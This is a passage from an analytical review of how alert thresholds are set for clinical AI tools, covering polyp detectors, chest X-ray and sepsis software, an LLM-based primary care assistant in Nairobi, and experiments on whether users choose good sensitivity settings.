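Here type B missed 8% of polyps and type A missed 1.3%, a sixfold difference. The method may exaggerate the gap a little, because the researchers added polyps to the reference list if any of the products found them and experts agreed. A polyp that only the most sensitive settings found therefore counted as a miss for all the others. Every setting still did better than the five endoscopists, who found between 65% and 82% of the polyps when they watched the same clips and pressed a key each time they saw one.

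The table also shows that a preset's name means little outside its own product. Augere's "high" setting detected about as many polyps as Olympus's less sensitive setting, with slightly more false alarms. An endoscopist who changed hospitals and chose "high" at the new one could end up with a less sensitive detector than before. Some of the researchers work for Augere, though the results are not especially favorable to its product.

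A software update can change the balance between sensitivity and false alarms without anyone choosing a new setting. When Troya and colleagues compared two versions of GI Genius, the newer one marked polyps in 68% of the frames that contained them, up from 51%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 2.75% to 3.80% of all frames. That gain in sensitivity is larger than an Endo-AID user would get by switching from type B to type A. But in the Norwegian clips, a later version differed little from an early one.

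All these figures describe software running on recordings. The effect on patients is known only for the sensitive preset compared with ordinary colonoscopy. In *Man Plus Machine*, Schauer, van Rijnsoever and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 776 patients in Auckland to colonoscopy with or without Endo-AID, always set to type A. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 63.4% of patients with the software and 57.3% without it. This difference could be due to chance, but it was statistically significant after adjustment for other factors. They found sessile serrated lesions in 23.5% of patients with the software and 15.5% without it. There was no difference in large polyps or cancers, which matter most to the patient. Olympus lent the equipment and gave a small grant.

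Reports of other trials tend to give results for each product, not for each preset. In an Italian trial of 1,158 patients, Endo-AID raised adenoma detection from 40.5% to 50.2%, but the trial's entry in the review *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* doesn't include the preset the endoscopists used. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which combines 48 trials, estimates that Endo-AID raises adenoma detection by a relative 26%. If most of the Endo-AID trials used type A, as Schauer and colleagues did, a hospital that selects type B can't assume it will get the same benefit.

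No published trial appears to have randomly assigned patients to type A or type B. Type B could do worse in practice, because it marks fewer polyps and marks them later. It could also do better than the recordings suggest if fewer false alarms make endoscopists take its alerts more seriously. In a survey reported in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, the most common concern about a polyp detector was false alarms, such as those caused by bubbles. Papachrysos and colleagues cite a study in which detectors became less useful once they raised more than five false alarms a minute.

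### Mammography and chest X-rays: the manufacturer usually chooses

In 2010, Hologic's program for detecting breast cancer on mammograms already offered nine combinations of settings, according to *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021). The settings covered two kinds of abnormality, masses and microcalcifications (tiny deposits of calcium), presumably with three levels for each. A clinic could therefore accept many false marks for one kind and few for the other. Gadala and colleagues add that some adjustable alerting tools come with no guidance on how to choose a setting.

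They also describe a 2001 mammography experiment in which additional false marks led readers to miss more possible cancers in the areas the program had left unmarked. A more sensitive software setting could have the same effect, and a test of the software alone would not detect it.

More recent products do not always have such a control. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026) had to test two unnamed commercial chest X-ray programs at the manufacturers' default thresholds, because adjustable thresholds and the underlying scores were not available for both. They used 1,707 X-rays from a Turkish hospital, with CT scans as the reference standard.

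The default settings reflected quite different strategies. Program A detected 91% of patients with visible fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) and program B detected 61%, but A also wrongly flagged 13% of patients without it, compared with about 5% for B. B found more of the 20 visible cases of collapsed lung (pneumothorax), 17 compared with A's 12. However, only 4% of B's pneumothorax alerts were correct, compared with 38% of A's, which implies roughly 400 false alarms from B and 20 from A. Twenty cases are too few to show which program is more sensitive, but the difference in false alarms is clear.

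Neither program is more sensitive for every finding. Program B rarely raises a false alarm about fluid but often raises one about a collapsed lung, and a hospital that can't adjust the thresholds can change this only by buying a different program. A fixed threshold can also perform differently in different parts of the hospital. Program B detected 72% of effusions on standard X-rays but only 45% on those taken with a portable machine, which hospitals use for patients who are too ill to move. The study tested the software and did not track patient outcomes.

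**How far can a hospital justify lowering the threshold?** *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a hospital stop lowering the threshold when one more percentage point of sensitivity would add more than one percentage point to the alert rate, the share of all X-rays that the software flags. The researchers, some of whom work for Siemens Healthineers, present this as the lowest justifiable threshold, not the best one. They estimated sensitivity from 563 X-rays selected to include many cases of disease, and alert rates from 15,786 routine X-rays taken at a Munich hospital in 2018.

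They contrast their rule with Youden's index, a standard method that picks the threshold with the largest gap between sensitivity and the false-positive rate. The two are closer than they look. Let S be sensitivity, F the share of people without the condition whom the software flags, and π the share of people who have the condition. The alert rate is then

A = π × S + (1 − π) × F

and therefore

S − A = (1 − π) × (S − F)

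The new rule picks the threshold where sensitivity minus the alert rate (S − A) is largest, while Youden's rule maximizes sensitivity minus the false-positive rate (S − F). Within a single group of patients, the two rules would normally pick the same threshold, because S − A = (1 − π)(S − F) and the prevalence, π, doesn't depend on the threshold. They differ in this study because sensitivity and alert rates come from different groups.

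The algebra also shows that, at the stopping point, the rule allows (1 − π) / π additional false alarms for each additional case found. That is roughly one for pleural effusion in inpatients, where π was about 47%, and 39 for pneumothorax in outpatients, where π was about 2.5%. The rule allows more false alarms per additional case for rarer conditions, regardless of how serious they are, and without any input from clinicians on how many would be acceptable.

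A radiologist read 200 of the routine inpatient X-rays and 200 of the outpatient ones, so readers can work out from the published percentages what happened when the new thresholds replaced the developer's.

| Finding | 200 inpatients | 200 outpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 16 more cases found, 24 more false alarms | 19 more cases found, 44 more false alarms |
| Consolidation (possible pneumonia) | 14 more cases found, 38 more false alarms | 21 more cases found, 88 more false alarms |
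| Pneumothorax | No more cases found, 1 more false alarm | No more cases found, 43 more false alarms |
| Nodules | No more cases found, 26 fewer false alarms | 2 more cases found, 83 more false alarms |

The change for effusion looks worthwhile. The software detected only 47% of outpatient effusions at the developer's threshold and 87% at the new one, with just over two more false alarms for each extra case detected. The new threshold for outpatient nodules is hard to defend because it would flag 65% of all outpatient X-rays. For inpatient nodules, the rule raised the threshold, which removed false alarms without losing any cases, though only 11 could have been lost.

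These results suggest that one threshold for a whole hospital can be wrong for some of its patients, and that a separate threshold for each finding and patient group could help. The study measured only the software's agreement with one radiologist, so it doesn't show that patients would benefit. The software was not yet on sale.

### Tuberculosis, sepsis and primary care: the institution chooses

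Software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis usually gives each image a score, and the screening programme sets the threshold score at which a person needs a laboratory test. A lower threshold misses fewer cases but requires more tests. The World Health Organization has recommended such software for people aged 15 and over since 2021, but there is no universal threshold, and programmes often choose one based on their budget. A programme that X-rays 10,000 people and can afford 1,000 laboratory tests has to set the threshold so that the software flags at most a tenth of them, and accept the resulting sensitivity.

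Hospitals face a similar choice with alerts for sepsis, the life-threatening response to infection. Many American hospitals use a sepsis model that the company Epic supplies with its electronic records, and each hospital can choose the score that triggers an alert. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested this model on past admissions to the University of Michigan's hospital. With an alert score of 6, it flagged 18% of admissions but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but it would also trigger alerts for more patients overall, most of whom do not have sepsis. No threshold will make a model work well if it is this poor at separating patients with sepsis from those without it.

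**AI Consult**, the Nairobi tool mentioned earlier, belongs to Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics. It uses a language model to read the clinician's notes during a visit and return one of three colours. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still reject the advice. Penda's staff decide what counts as red by editing the definitions and examples in the prompt.

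In early testing, the tool raised too many red alerts about incomplete patient histories. The alerts were reasonable, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, but acting on all of them would have required too great a change in how clinicians wrote their notes. Penda therefore relaxed the standard but kept missing vital signs as a reason for a red alert, adding examples to the prompt to make sure of this. The looser standard helps keep clinicians from learning to ignore the pop-ups, but some incomplete histories no longer trigger a red alert.

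Independent physicians rated a sample of visits without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool, so their ratings can be used to check what the colours meant.

| Part of the visit | Final colour red: visits with an error | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |
| Choice of tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |

The colours tracked the quality of diagnosis and treatment, but not the quality of test choices. The physicians found an error in a third of the treatment plans that ended with a green tick. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, since two physicians rating the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error.

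The study covered 39,849 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been due to chance. Penda then began coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those who could not see the alerts. Penda was also revising the prompt and speeding up the software in that first month, so it isn't possible to say how much the choice of threshold contributed. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

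AI Consult has better evidence on patient outcomes than most of the products in this section. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and in 2.0% of the 4,654 whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The researchers conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

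An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. It judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92%, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28% of cases, so the alerts seem to have been right more often than clinicians treated them as right.

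Few of the alerts were wrong, which suggests that Penda's definition of red is not too loose. The panel did not review the cases the tool had marked yellow or green, so its review doesn't show whether the definition is too strict. Penda could find out by giving some clinicians a broader definition of red and comparing their patients' results, but both studies only compared clinicians who saw the alerts with clinicians who did not.

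## Can people choose a good setting?

An endoscopist who switches a polyp detector from type A to type B, or a hospital that raises the score at which its sepsis alert goes off, needs to know roughly what the change will do. Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, analysed when users of an alerting tool can adjust its threshold correctly. They concluded that users are unlikely to choose the best setting because they often can't identify it. The right threshold is hard to work out, especially because people react strongly to false alarms, and users have trouble collecting the information they would need.

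### How the two obstacles arise in hospitals

People who work with alerts experience every false alarm but may never notice a miss, because a missed patient triggers no alert. *Alarm Management in Intensive Care* reports that staff mostly paused or ignored alarms unless they were red. Nurses, in consultation with physicians, adjusted the alarm limits to each patient's condition to avoid unnecessary alarms. That is a sensible reason to change a limit, but it concerns only false alarms, not misses.

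Clinicians may not be able to predict what a setting will do from the number on the control either. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside tool that estimates the risk that a patient will deteriorate within 12 hours. Its developers first set the alert threshold at 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tool almost never estimated a risk that high, because deterioration followed only 4.4% of the time windows it assessed. In one test, it raised an alert in 621 of 160,748 windows and caught 13% of the hospital stays in which the patient deteriorated. To catch 90% of the windows that preceded a deterioration, staff would have to accept about 12 alerts for each correct one, although grouping repeated alerts reduces that burden a lot.

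To choose well, a user has to know how many cases each threshold would catch and how many false alarms it would raise. People can rarely learn this from their own experience. Suppose a doctor compares two settings with sensitivities of 90% and 70%, and eventually learns every patient's true diagnosis. The 70% setting would still catch at least nine of ten true cases about one time in seven, so the doctor could easily mistake it for the better one.

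An institution that keeps records can also estimate how other settings would have worked on past cases. In *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency*, researchers calculated how different limits would have affected 2,025 blood pressure alerts from patients who measured themselves at home. Raising the systolic limit by 10 mmHg would have cut systolic alerts by 54%, and raising the diastolic limit by 5 mmHg would have cut diastolic alerts by 47%. A nurse who tried a few limits on a few patients would probably not have discovered how much difference such small changes make.

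### Choosing a setting compared with receiving one

Three laboratory experiments compared people who could adjust a tool with people who used a fixed version. None involved clinicians.

The earliest study, by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen (1998), had people detect events with the help of warnings. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, 2010) reports that participants in that study who adjusted the warning threshold themselves performed almost as well as those whose system set the best threshold automatically, but moved it in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. Both findings can be true if many of the errors were small, because performance usually changes little near the best threshold.

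Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes (2002), in *Influence of user participation on DSS use and decision accuracy*, tested two versions of a business forecasting program. In one version, users could change the look of the screen and choose among several forecasting models. In the other, they could do neither, and the program picked the best model for them and told them the advantage of this. Both groups could then alter the forecast by hand.

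Users who had control were much more satisfied with the forecasts than users without it, but they chose a poor model in about half the cases, and their forecasts were slightly less accurate overall. When they chose a model close to the best one, they were far more accurate than the users without control. This doesn't show that choosing a model improves forecasts, since people who choose well may also be better forecasters. The flexible version changed both the screen and the choice of model, so we can't tell from this experiment which change made users more satisfied.

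A later review, *The Design Features of Forecasting Support Systems and their Effectiveness* (Fildes, Goodwin and Lawrence, 2003), adds that forecasters try to make up for a badly chosen method with large manual adjustments, which are a poor substitute for a better method. A clinician who chose an unsuitable preset could similarly end up overriding many of its recommendations.

*Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds* (Wiczorek and Zirk, 2019) reports the most favourable result. In a simulated computer security task, people who could choose the alarm threshold followed the alarms more often and performed better than people with a fixed threshold. However, the fixed threshold was low and produced many false alarms, and people who could choose tended to prefer higher thresholds. The benefit may therefore have come from the higher threshold rather than from having a choice. A third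 group with a fixed high threshold would have helped to separate the two explanations.

People who chose their own setting did about as well as, or slightly worse than, people with the best fixed setting, and better than people with a setting that raised many false alarms. A hospital with good data and a clear goal may therefore gain little accuracy by letting users choose, while one with a badly chosen default could gain more. Wiczorek and Zirk also found that people who were more willing to take financial risks chose higher thresholds. If clinicians do the same, the chance that a patient's condition is missed could depend partly on the attitude to risk of whoever set the tool.

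### How far people move a threshold

Botzer and colleagues looked more closely at what people get wrong in two experiments with engineering students, 72 in the first and 57 in the second. The students had to decide whether to manufacture products, some of which were faulty. A simulated sensor measured each product and showed red if the reading was above a threshold and green if it was below. The students had no other information about individual products, so their best policy was always to follow the colour.

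Participants set the threshold with a slider at the start of each batch of 40 products and could move it after every ten products. After each decision, the screen showed whether they had been right and how many points they had lost. They could earn up to about $7 in the first experiment and $4 in the second, depending on their score.

All the students knew what share of the products was faulty and how many points they lost for each kind of error. One group had only this information. A second group could also see the sensitivity and false-alarm rate of any threshold they considered. A third group could see each threshold's predictive values, meaning how likely a product was to be faulty after a red signal and intact after a green one.

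The best threshold follows from the same reasoning as the treatment threshold of Pauker and Kassirer. If p is the share of products that are faulty, H is the cost of rejecting an intact product and B is the cost of missing a faulty one, then

β* = ((1 − p) / p) × (H / B)

A reading at the threshold is β times as common among faulty products as among intact ones, and β* is the best value of β. The slider showed the natural logarithm of β, from −4 to 4, and a higher setting gave fewer red signals. For example, if 15% of products are faulty, a false alarm loses 120 points and a miss loses 50, β* is (0.85 / 0.15) × (120 / 50) = 13.6, which is 2.6 on the slider.

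The table compares the best setting for each batch with the average setting in the two groups that received extra information.

| Share faulty and cost of errors | Best setting | Group that saw predictive values | Group that saw sensitivity and false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| 15%; miss 120, false alarm 50 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 15%; miss 50, false alarm 120 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
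| 85%; miss 120, false alarm 50 | −2.6 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| 85%; miss 50, false alarm 120 | −0.9 | −1.7 | 0.0 |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| 30%; miss 50, false alarm 120 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 30%; miss 50, false alarm 9 | −0.9 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 85%; miss 50, false alarm 120 | −0.9 | −1.6 | −0.3 |

On average, students moved the slider in the right direction but not far enough. In the first experiment, the ideal setting was 3.5 units higher when 15% of products were faulty than when 85% were. Across all three groups, the actual difference was 1.9 units, just over half the necessary adjustment. The ideal setting was also about 1.7 units higher when false alarms were the costlier error, but students' settings differed by less than 0.5 units, only about a quarter of the necessary adjustment. Practice did little to improve their adjustment for the costs.

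Individual students varied a great deal around these averages. The standard deviation was about two units, a quarter of the slider's length, so many students must have been much further from the best setting than the averages were.

Students who saw predictive values lost the fewest points on average in both experiments. In the first, they lost 8.7 points per product, compared with 9.9 for students who saw sensitivity and the false-alarm rate and 11.8 for those who saw no extra information. In the second, the losses were 7.5, 9.5 and 12.8 points. The advantage of predictive values over no extra information was statistically clear, but the advantage over sensitivity and the false-alarm rate was not clear in either experiment.

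Even the best group did much worse than it could have. Based on the detection rates Botzer and colleagues report, a student who always chose the best threshold and followed the colour would have lost only about five points per product in either experiment. Students ignored the colour in up to a tenth of decisions, which caused some of the extra loss, but much of it probably came from the thresholds they chose.

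Small errors in the setting did little harm. In the batch where 85% of products were faulty and misses were heavily penalized, the best setting would have lost about 4.4 points per product. The average setting in the group that saw predictive values was 0.7 units from the best and would have lost about 4.8 points. The average setting in the group that saw sensitivity and the false-alarm rate was 1.8 units away and would have lost about 7.5. A clinician probably doesn't need to find the exact optimum, but staying near the middle can do much more harm when the best setting is extreme.

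Predictive values helped students adjust to the share of faulty products, but much less to changes in costs. In the first experiment, students who saw these values moved the slider by 3.6 units when the share changed, close to the ideal of 3.5, but by only about 0.2 units when the costs changed. In the second experiment, the average setting of students who saw predictive values was furthest from the optimum when the cost of false alarms dropped. Students who saw sensitivity and the false-alarm rate came closer in that batch. Averaged over the experiment's three batches, the two groups were about equally far from the best setting.

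The students' explanations suggest why. Many said they looked for a threshold that gave about 95% on one measure and about 85% on the other. With predictive values on the screen, this rule produces very different thresholds for common and rare faults, as it should, but it takes little account of how serious each kind of error is. Botzer and colleagues think the students found it hard to accept that a good threshold can have a middling predictive value.

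This way of choosing could be dangerous when a disease is rare. Botzer and colleagues point out that someone who insists on a positive predictive value of at least 80% will detect very few faults when faults are rare. If a disease affected one person in 1,000 and the tool were as accurate as the sensor in the experiment, someone with the same 80% minimum would choose a threshold that detected only about 3% of cases.

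This limits how strongly the experiments support showing predictive values to clinicians. When a tool gives an accurate probability of disease for each patient, that probability already reflects how common the disease is. The clinician still has to judge how serious each type of error is relative to the other, and predictive values did not improve that judgement. They could still help a clinic predict its workload or set a threshold on a raw score that isn't a probability.

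Botzer and colleagues recommend that designers calculate the threshold and set it automatically whenever possible. That was easy in their experiment because they had fixed the penalty for each error in advance.

### When the best setting depends on the user

The students in these experiments had only the colour to judge by. A clinician also examines the patient, reads the notes and may spot a problem the tool missed. Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues (2000), in *An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds*, treat a driver and a collision warning as a team of two decision makers. In their model, the best threshold for the team generally differs from the best one for a single decision maker. A hospital that calculates a threshold from the tool's accuracy alone may therefore get it wrong.

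It may be hard to tell by reasoning alone which way to adjust a setting. Gadala and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm for drivers. Novices miss more dangers than experts do, so they might need a more sensitive alarm. But they may also brake suddenly at a false alarm that an expert would ignore, which might call for a less sensitive one. Only a test can show which effect matters more for a given alarm.

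Gadala and colleagues ran such a test with a simulated spell-checker. They recruited 47 people, most of them students, to correct two easy and two difficult passages of about 650 words each. The spell-checker highlighted suspicious words in red but did not suggest corrections, and the researchers warned participants that it made mistakes. Each person edited one easy and one difficult passage with a sensitive threshold, and the other two with a more specific one.

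In an easy passage, the sensitive version marked all 13 planted misspellings but also wrongly marked nine correct words. The specific version missed six of the misspellings and wrongly marked three correct words. Each version therefore made nine errors, but of different kinds. The difficult passages followed the same pattern, with 12 errors for each version.

Averaged over all editors, the choice of threshold made little difference. In the easy passages, 6.8 errors remained with the sensitive version and 7.5 with the specific one. In the difficult passages, 11.6 and 12.0 remained. But the effect of the threshold differed between stronger and weaker editors.

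| | Better threshold in easy passages | Better threshold in difficult passages |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger editors | Sensitive, with 30% fewer errors | Little difference |
| Weaker editors | Specific | Sensitive |

The evidence for this pattern is moderate. Gadala and colleagues ran eight tests of whether the better threshold depended on ability, using different passages, measures of ability and definitions of an error. Only one result was statistically significant, and it relied on a measure of ability that counted errors in the same passages. The evidence that ability and difficulty together affect the choice is stronger. Three of four tests were significant, and the fourth was close. One of the significant tests measured ability with a separate dictation exercise and counted errors in the corrected text, so using the same passages to measure ability and count errors can't explain the whole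 result.

At the end, 35 participants said which version they preferred. They were not significantly more likely to choose the version with which they had made fewer errors. Stronger spellers were no better at choosing, and neither were people who had made far fewer errors with one version than with the other.

The experiment had only 35 participants, so it could have missed a modest ability to choose well. Participants also never had to pick a version and then work with it, but only stated a preference afterwards, without seeing their scores. Still, a clinician would form an opinion of a polyp detector or an alert in much the same way, by using it for a while and noticing how it feels. Gadala and colleagues recommend that suppliers and organisations test the thresholds on real users and tasks and give guidance based on the results, instead of leaving the choice to preference.

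### How much applies to clinicians

Clinicians differ from these participants in ways that could make their choices better or worse. No published experiment appears to have measured how close the thresholds clinicians set come to an agreed optimum, so the two groups can only be compared indirectly.

Clinicians know things about individual patients that a general threshold doesn't take into account. In the home monitoring study, doctors had medical reasons to change the limits for three of the 25 patients who generated the most alerts. They could accept, for instance, a slow heart rate that caused no symptoms, or a higher blood pressure in someone who seemed unable to tolerate the drugs for it. Changing the limits for these three would have saved staff from handling 265 alerts. Intensive care staff surveyed in *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management*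 also considered existing illnesses important when setting limits for heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen.

This kind of knowledge is a good reason to let clinicians adjust a tool for a particular patient, but it is less clear whether the knowledge helps them choose a strategy for all their patients. Good spellers were no better than poor ones at identifying the more helpful spell-checker, and engineering students who had taken statistics courses still gave too little weight to the consequences of errors. An excellent radiologist may have no special insight into the effect of lowering a threshold from 0.3 to 0.2.

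**Feedback.** The students set their thresholds badly even though they learned the result of every decision within seconds. A doctor who sends a patient home may learn of a missed diagnosis weeks later, or never, and is more likely to hear about it if the patient returns to the same hospital. False alarms are much easier to notice, so clinicians see mainly one kind of error and will probably find it harder than the students did to set a good threshold.

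The person who sets the threshold may also experience the two errors differently. The students lost points for both, but in a hospital a false alarm takes up the clinician's time, while a miss mainly harms the patient. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), sleep specialists who wanted fewer alerts gave time as their reason, although six of the eight participants did not want a slider to adjust the number of alerts themselves. False alarms can also harm patients, through needless tests or because staff stop responding, so a preference for fewer alerts isn't necessarily selfish.

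The students knew exactly how many points they would lose for a miss and for a false alarm. Clinicians have no such scoring system, and they disagree about how much weight each error should get. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant and can help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. When researchers asked clinicians from different countries what risk would justify advanced surgery, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 false positives for each true positive, while a 40% threshold means accepting at most three for every two.

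These thresholds imply cost ratios that differ by a factor of nearly 13. On the students' slider, that would be a gap of about 2.5 units, larger than the difference between the best setting and either group's average in any row of the table above. So disagreement about values could affect a clinical setting more than the errors of judgement the experiment measured. It also means there may be no single best setting against which to judge a clinician's choice. Someone who chooses 5% may have misunderstood the control, or may think a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary operation. To tell which, researchers would have to ask clinicians first how they weigh these two harms, then check whether their settings matched their answers.

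Clinicians can choose a setting as a team, with data to guide them. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a hospital programme that gives the clinical team a table for each new tool, showing the number of alerts, the positive predictive value and the sensitivity at several thresholds, all calculated from past patients. The table makes the information much easier to collect, and it includes what the students found most useful as well as how many cases each threshold would miss.

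The table doesn't show the team how to weigh the errors. One of the programme's approaches is to pick a threshold by the number of alerts needed to find one true case, such as two or three. This requires a positive predictive value of 50% or 33% whatever the disease. It is a more lenient version of the students' rule and has the same weakness, because a limit of two alerts per case may be far too strict for a deadly condition with a safe treatment. Another approach is Youden's index, which *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* rejects because it treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important.

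Teams can also revise a threshold after using it. *Managing Critical Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Oncology Settings* describes cancer clinics where patients reported their symptoms electronically and severe answers triggered an alert. Staff debated the thresholds at length and revisited them many times. When dashboards showed many alerts for pain on the day after surgery, when pain is normal, staff stopped certain questions from triggering alerts in the first few days. The change seems reasonable, but the dashboards tracked the number of alerts and the workload, and a team that relies on such figures will find thresholds that are too low more easily than thresholds that are too high.

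*From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that the team agree on an alert budget before developers train the model. In its example, staff in a 20-bed intensive care unit assess each patient six times a day and will tolerate at most two alerts a day, with at least one in three leading to action. The tool may therefore flag no more than 1.7% of assessments. Staff can probably set such a limit more confidently than they can say how many times worse a missed patient is than a false alarm, since they know how much time they have. But the budget covers only false alarms and workload, so the team would still have to check how many deteriorating patients the tool would miss at that threshold, and be willing to reject the tool if the number was too high.

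## What do clinicians say and do when they are offered a setting?

The students in the laboratory experiments had to choose a threshold, but clinicians may not want to, and those who do may have reasons that a points penalty doesn't capture. The evidence comes from small studies, and the two most informative seem to disagree. In one, half of a group of sleep scorers wanted a less sensitive tool, but most of the group did not want to adjust it themselves. In the other, pathology professionals could adjust the tool, and just over half usually kept it at its most sensitive level.

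### Sleep scorers: fewer false marks, but no slider

During an overnight sleep study, a laboratory records a patient's brain waves, breathing, pulse and muscle activity. A scorer then marks each arousal, a brief disruption of sleep, on the recording. The number of arousals per hour helps doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea.

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, eight professional scorers, all with at least four years' experience, used a program that highlights where an arousal probably begins. They could accept a suggestion, ignore it, or mark an arousal the program missed. Each scored the first part of the night for four patients. For two patients, the program made suggestions from the start, and for the other two, the scorers worked alone first and then reviewed their marks with the program's help. For one patient in each pair, the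 program also explained its suggestions and showed its threshold, which the scorers could not change.

The developers had set the threshold low so that the program would miss few arousals. They chose the value that gave the highest F2 score on the training data:

F2 = 5 × TP / (5 × TP + 4 × FN + FP)

where TP is the number of arousals the program finds, FN the number it misses and FP the number of false marks. Because of the 4 in front of FN, a miss lowers the score much more than a false mark does. On two of the study's recordings, the program found 130 of 160 arousals and made 80 false marks, which gives an F2 score of 0.76. From that point, it could make up to five more false marks to find one more arousal and still improve its score. The more common F1 score, which counts a miss and a false mark equally, would have allowed only one. Choosing F2 was therefore a decision about how much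 of the scorers' time an extra arousal is worth.

At the end of the study, the scorers filled in a questionnaire which explained that the threshold was low, and that this reduced misses but led to more false marks. Four of the eight wanted a higher threshold, three thought it was appropriate and one wanted it lower. Those who wanted it higher mainly cited time. One wrote, "Too many false arousals. I get somewhat delayed by this." Another preferred adding a few forgotten arousals by hand to deleting many false ones. One scorer commented more favourably on the low threshold because the extra marks prompted them to reconsider their own scoring. The wording of the question may have encouraged complaints, since it described the false marks at greater length than the arousals the low threshold would catch.

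Six of the eight scorers did not want a slider to adjust the threshold themselves. Five wanted a different threshold and only two were open to a slider, so at least three wanted the threshold changed but did not want to do it themselves. However, one scorer asked elsewhere in the questionnaire for an option to set how strict the program is.

The researchers conclude that scorers are reluctant to fine-tune the program and suggest offering two or three vetted presets instead. This is plausible, but the questionnaire had no question about presets, and in their published comments the scorers explain their views on the threshold, not on the slider. The program already let them adjust channels, colours and filters, and one scorer complained that its many submenus made it complicated, so some may have objected to another control rather than to choosing a strategy.

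### Were the scorers right to want a higher threshold?

The results depend on which marks count as correct. The researchers used two standards. One was the scoring from routine care at the German hospital that supplied the recordings. The program had learned from this scoring. The other was a consensus that combined the hospital's marks with those the eight participants made without help. The table shows the results for the two recordings that participants scored alone and then reviewed.

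| | Hospital's scoring | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Arousals in the two recordings | 160 | 76 |
| Program: correct marks | 130 | 73 |
| Program: false marks | 80 | 137 |
| Average scorer alone: correct marks | 58 | 51 |
| Average scorer alone: false marks | 50 | 56 |
| Average scorer after review: correct marks | 88 | 64 |
| Average scorer after review: false marks | 66 | 90 |

Most of the program's marks were correct according to the hospital's scoring, but almost two-thirds were false according to the consensus. A scorer who agreed with the consensus would have had good reason to find the program too sensitive, while one who agreed with the hospital might have been happy with it. The scorers also differed greatly, with one making 48 marks and another making 212 when they worked alone on the same two recordings.

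All eight scorers had more marks after the review than before, whatever they thought of the threshold. The average increase was about 47 marks, of which around 30 were correct by the hospital's scoring but only 13 by the consensus. So the low threshold took up the scorers' time and also changed their results. Whether it improved them depends on whether they are judged against the hospital's scoring or the consensus.

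The scorer who preferred to add forgotten arousals by hand was assuming that a person would notice them. By the hospital's scoring, the average scorer working alone found only 36% of arousals. By the consensus, which is partly based on the scorers' own marks, the figure was 67%. With a higher threshold, the program would point out fewer of the arousals that scorers overlook. (The scorers also didn't have to delete false suggestions, because the program left out any they had not accepted. The cost of a false mark was mainly the time it took to look at it.)

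The best threshold also depends on how a person uses the program. In one session, a scorer checked only the program's suggestions and finished in 5 minutes, compared with a median of 18. A scorer who works this way would not catch any arousal the program missed, so a higher threshold would be much riskier for them than for someone who reads the whole recording.

### Pathologists: mostly "highest" or "medium"

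Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, gave users a real control. They asked 32 pathology professionals at ten American institutions (12 specialists, 6 general pathologists, 10 residents and 4 medical students) to find dividing cells, or mitoses, in images of meningiomas, a common kind of brain tumour. The participants examined 48 images without help, then the same images about three months later with an AI program that drew boxes around possible mitoses.

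A slider set the program's sensitivity to "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" or "highest". At a higher level, the program also showed boxes on the image for cells it scored as less likely to be mitoses. The researchers told the participants nothing about the program's accuracy, so the participants had no figures for how many mitoses each level would find or how many false boxes it would add. They saw their own results only after finishing all the images.

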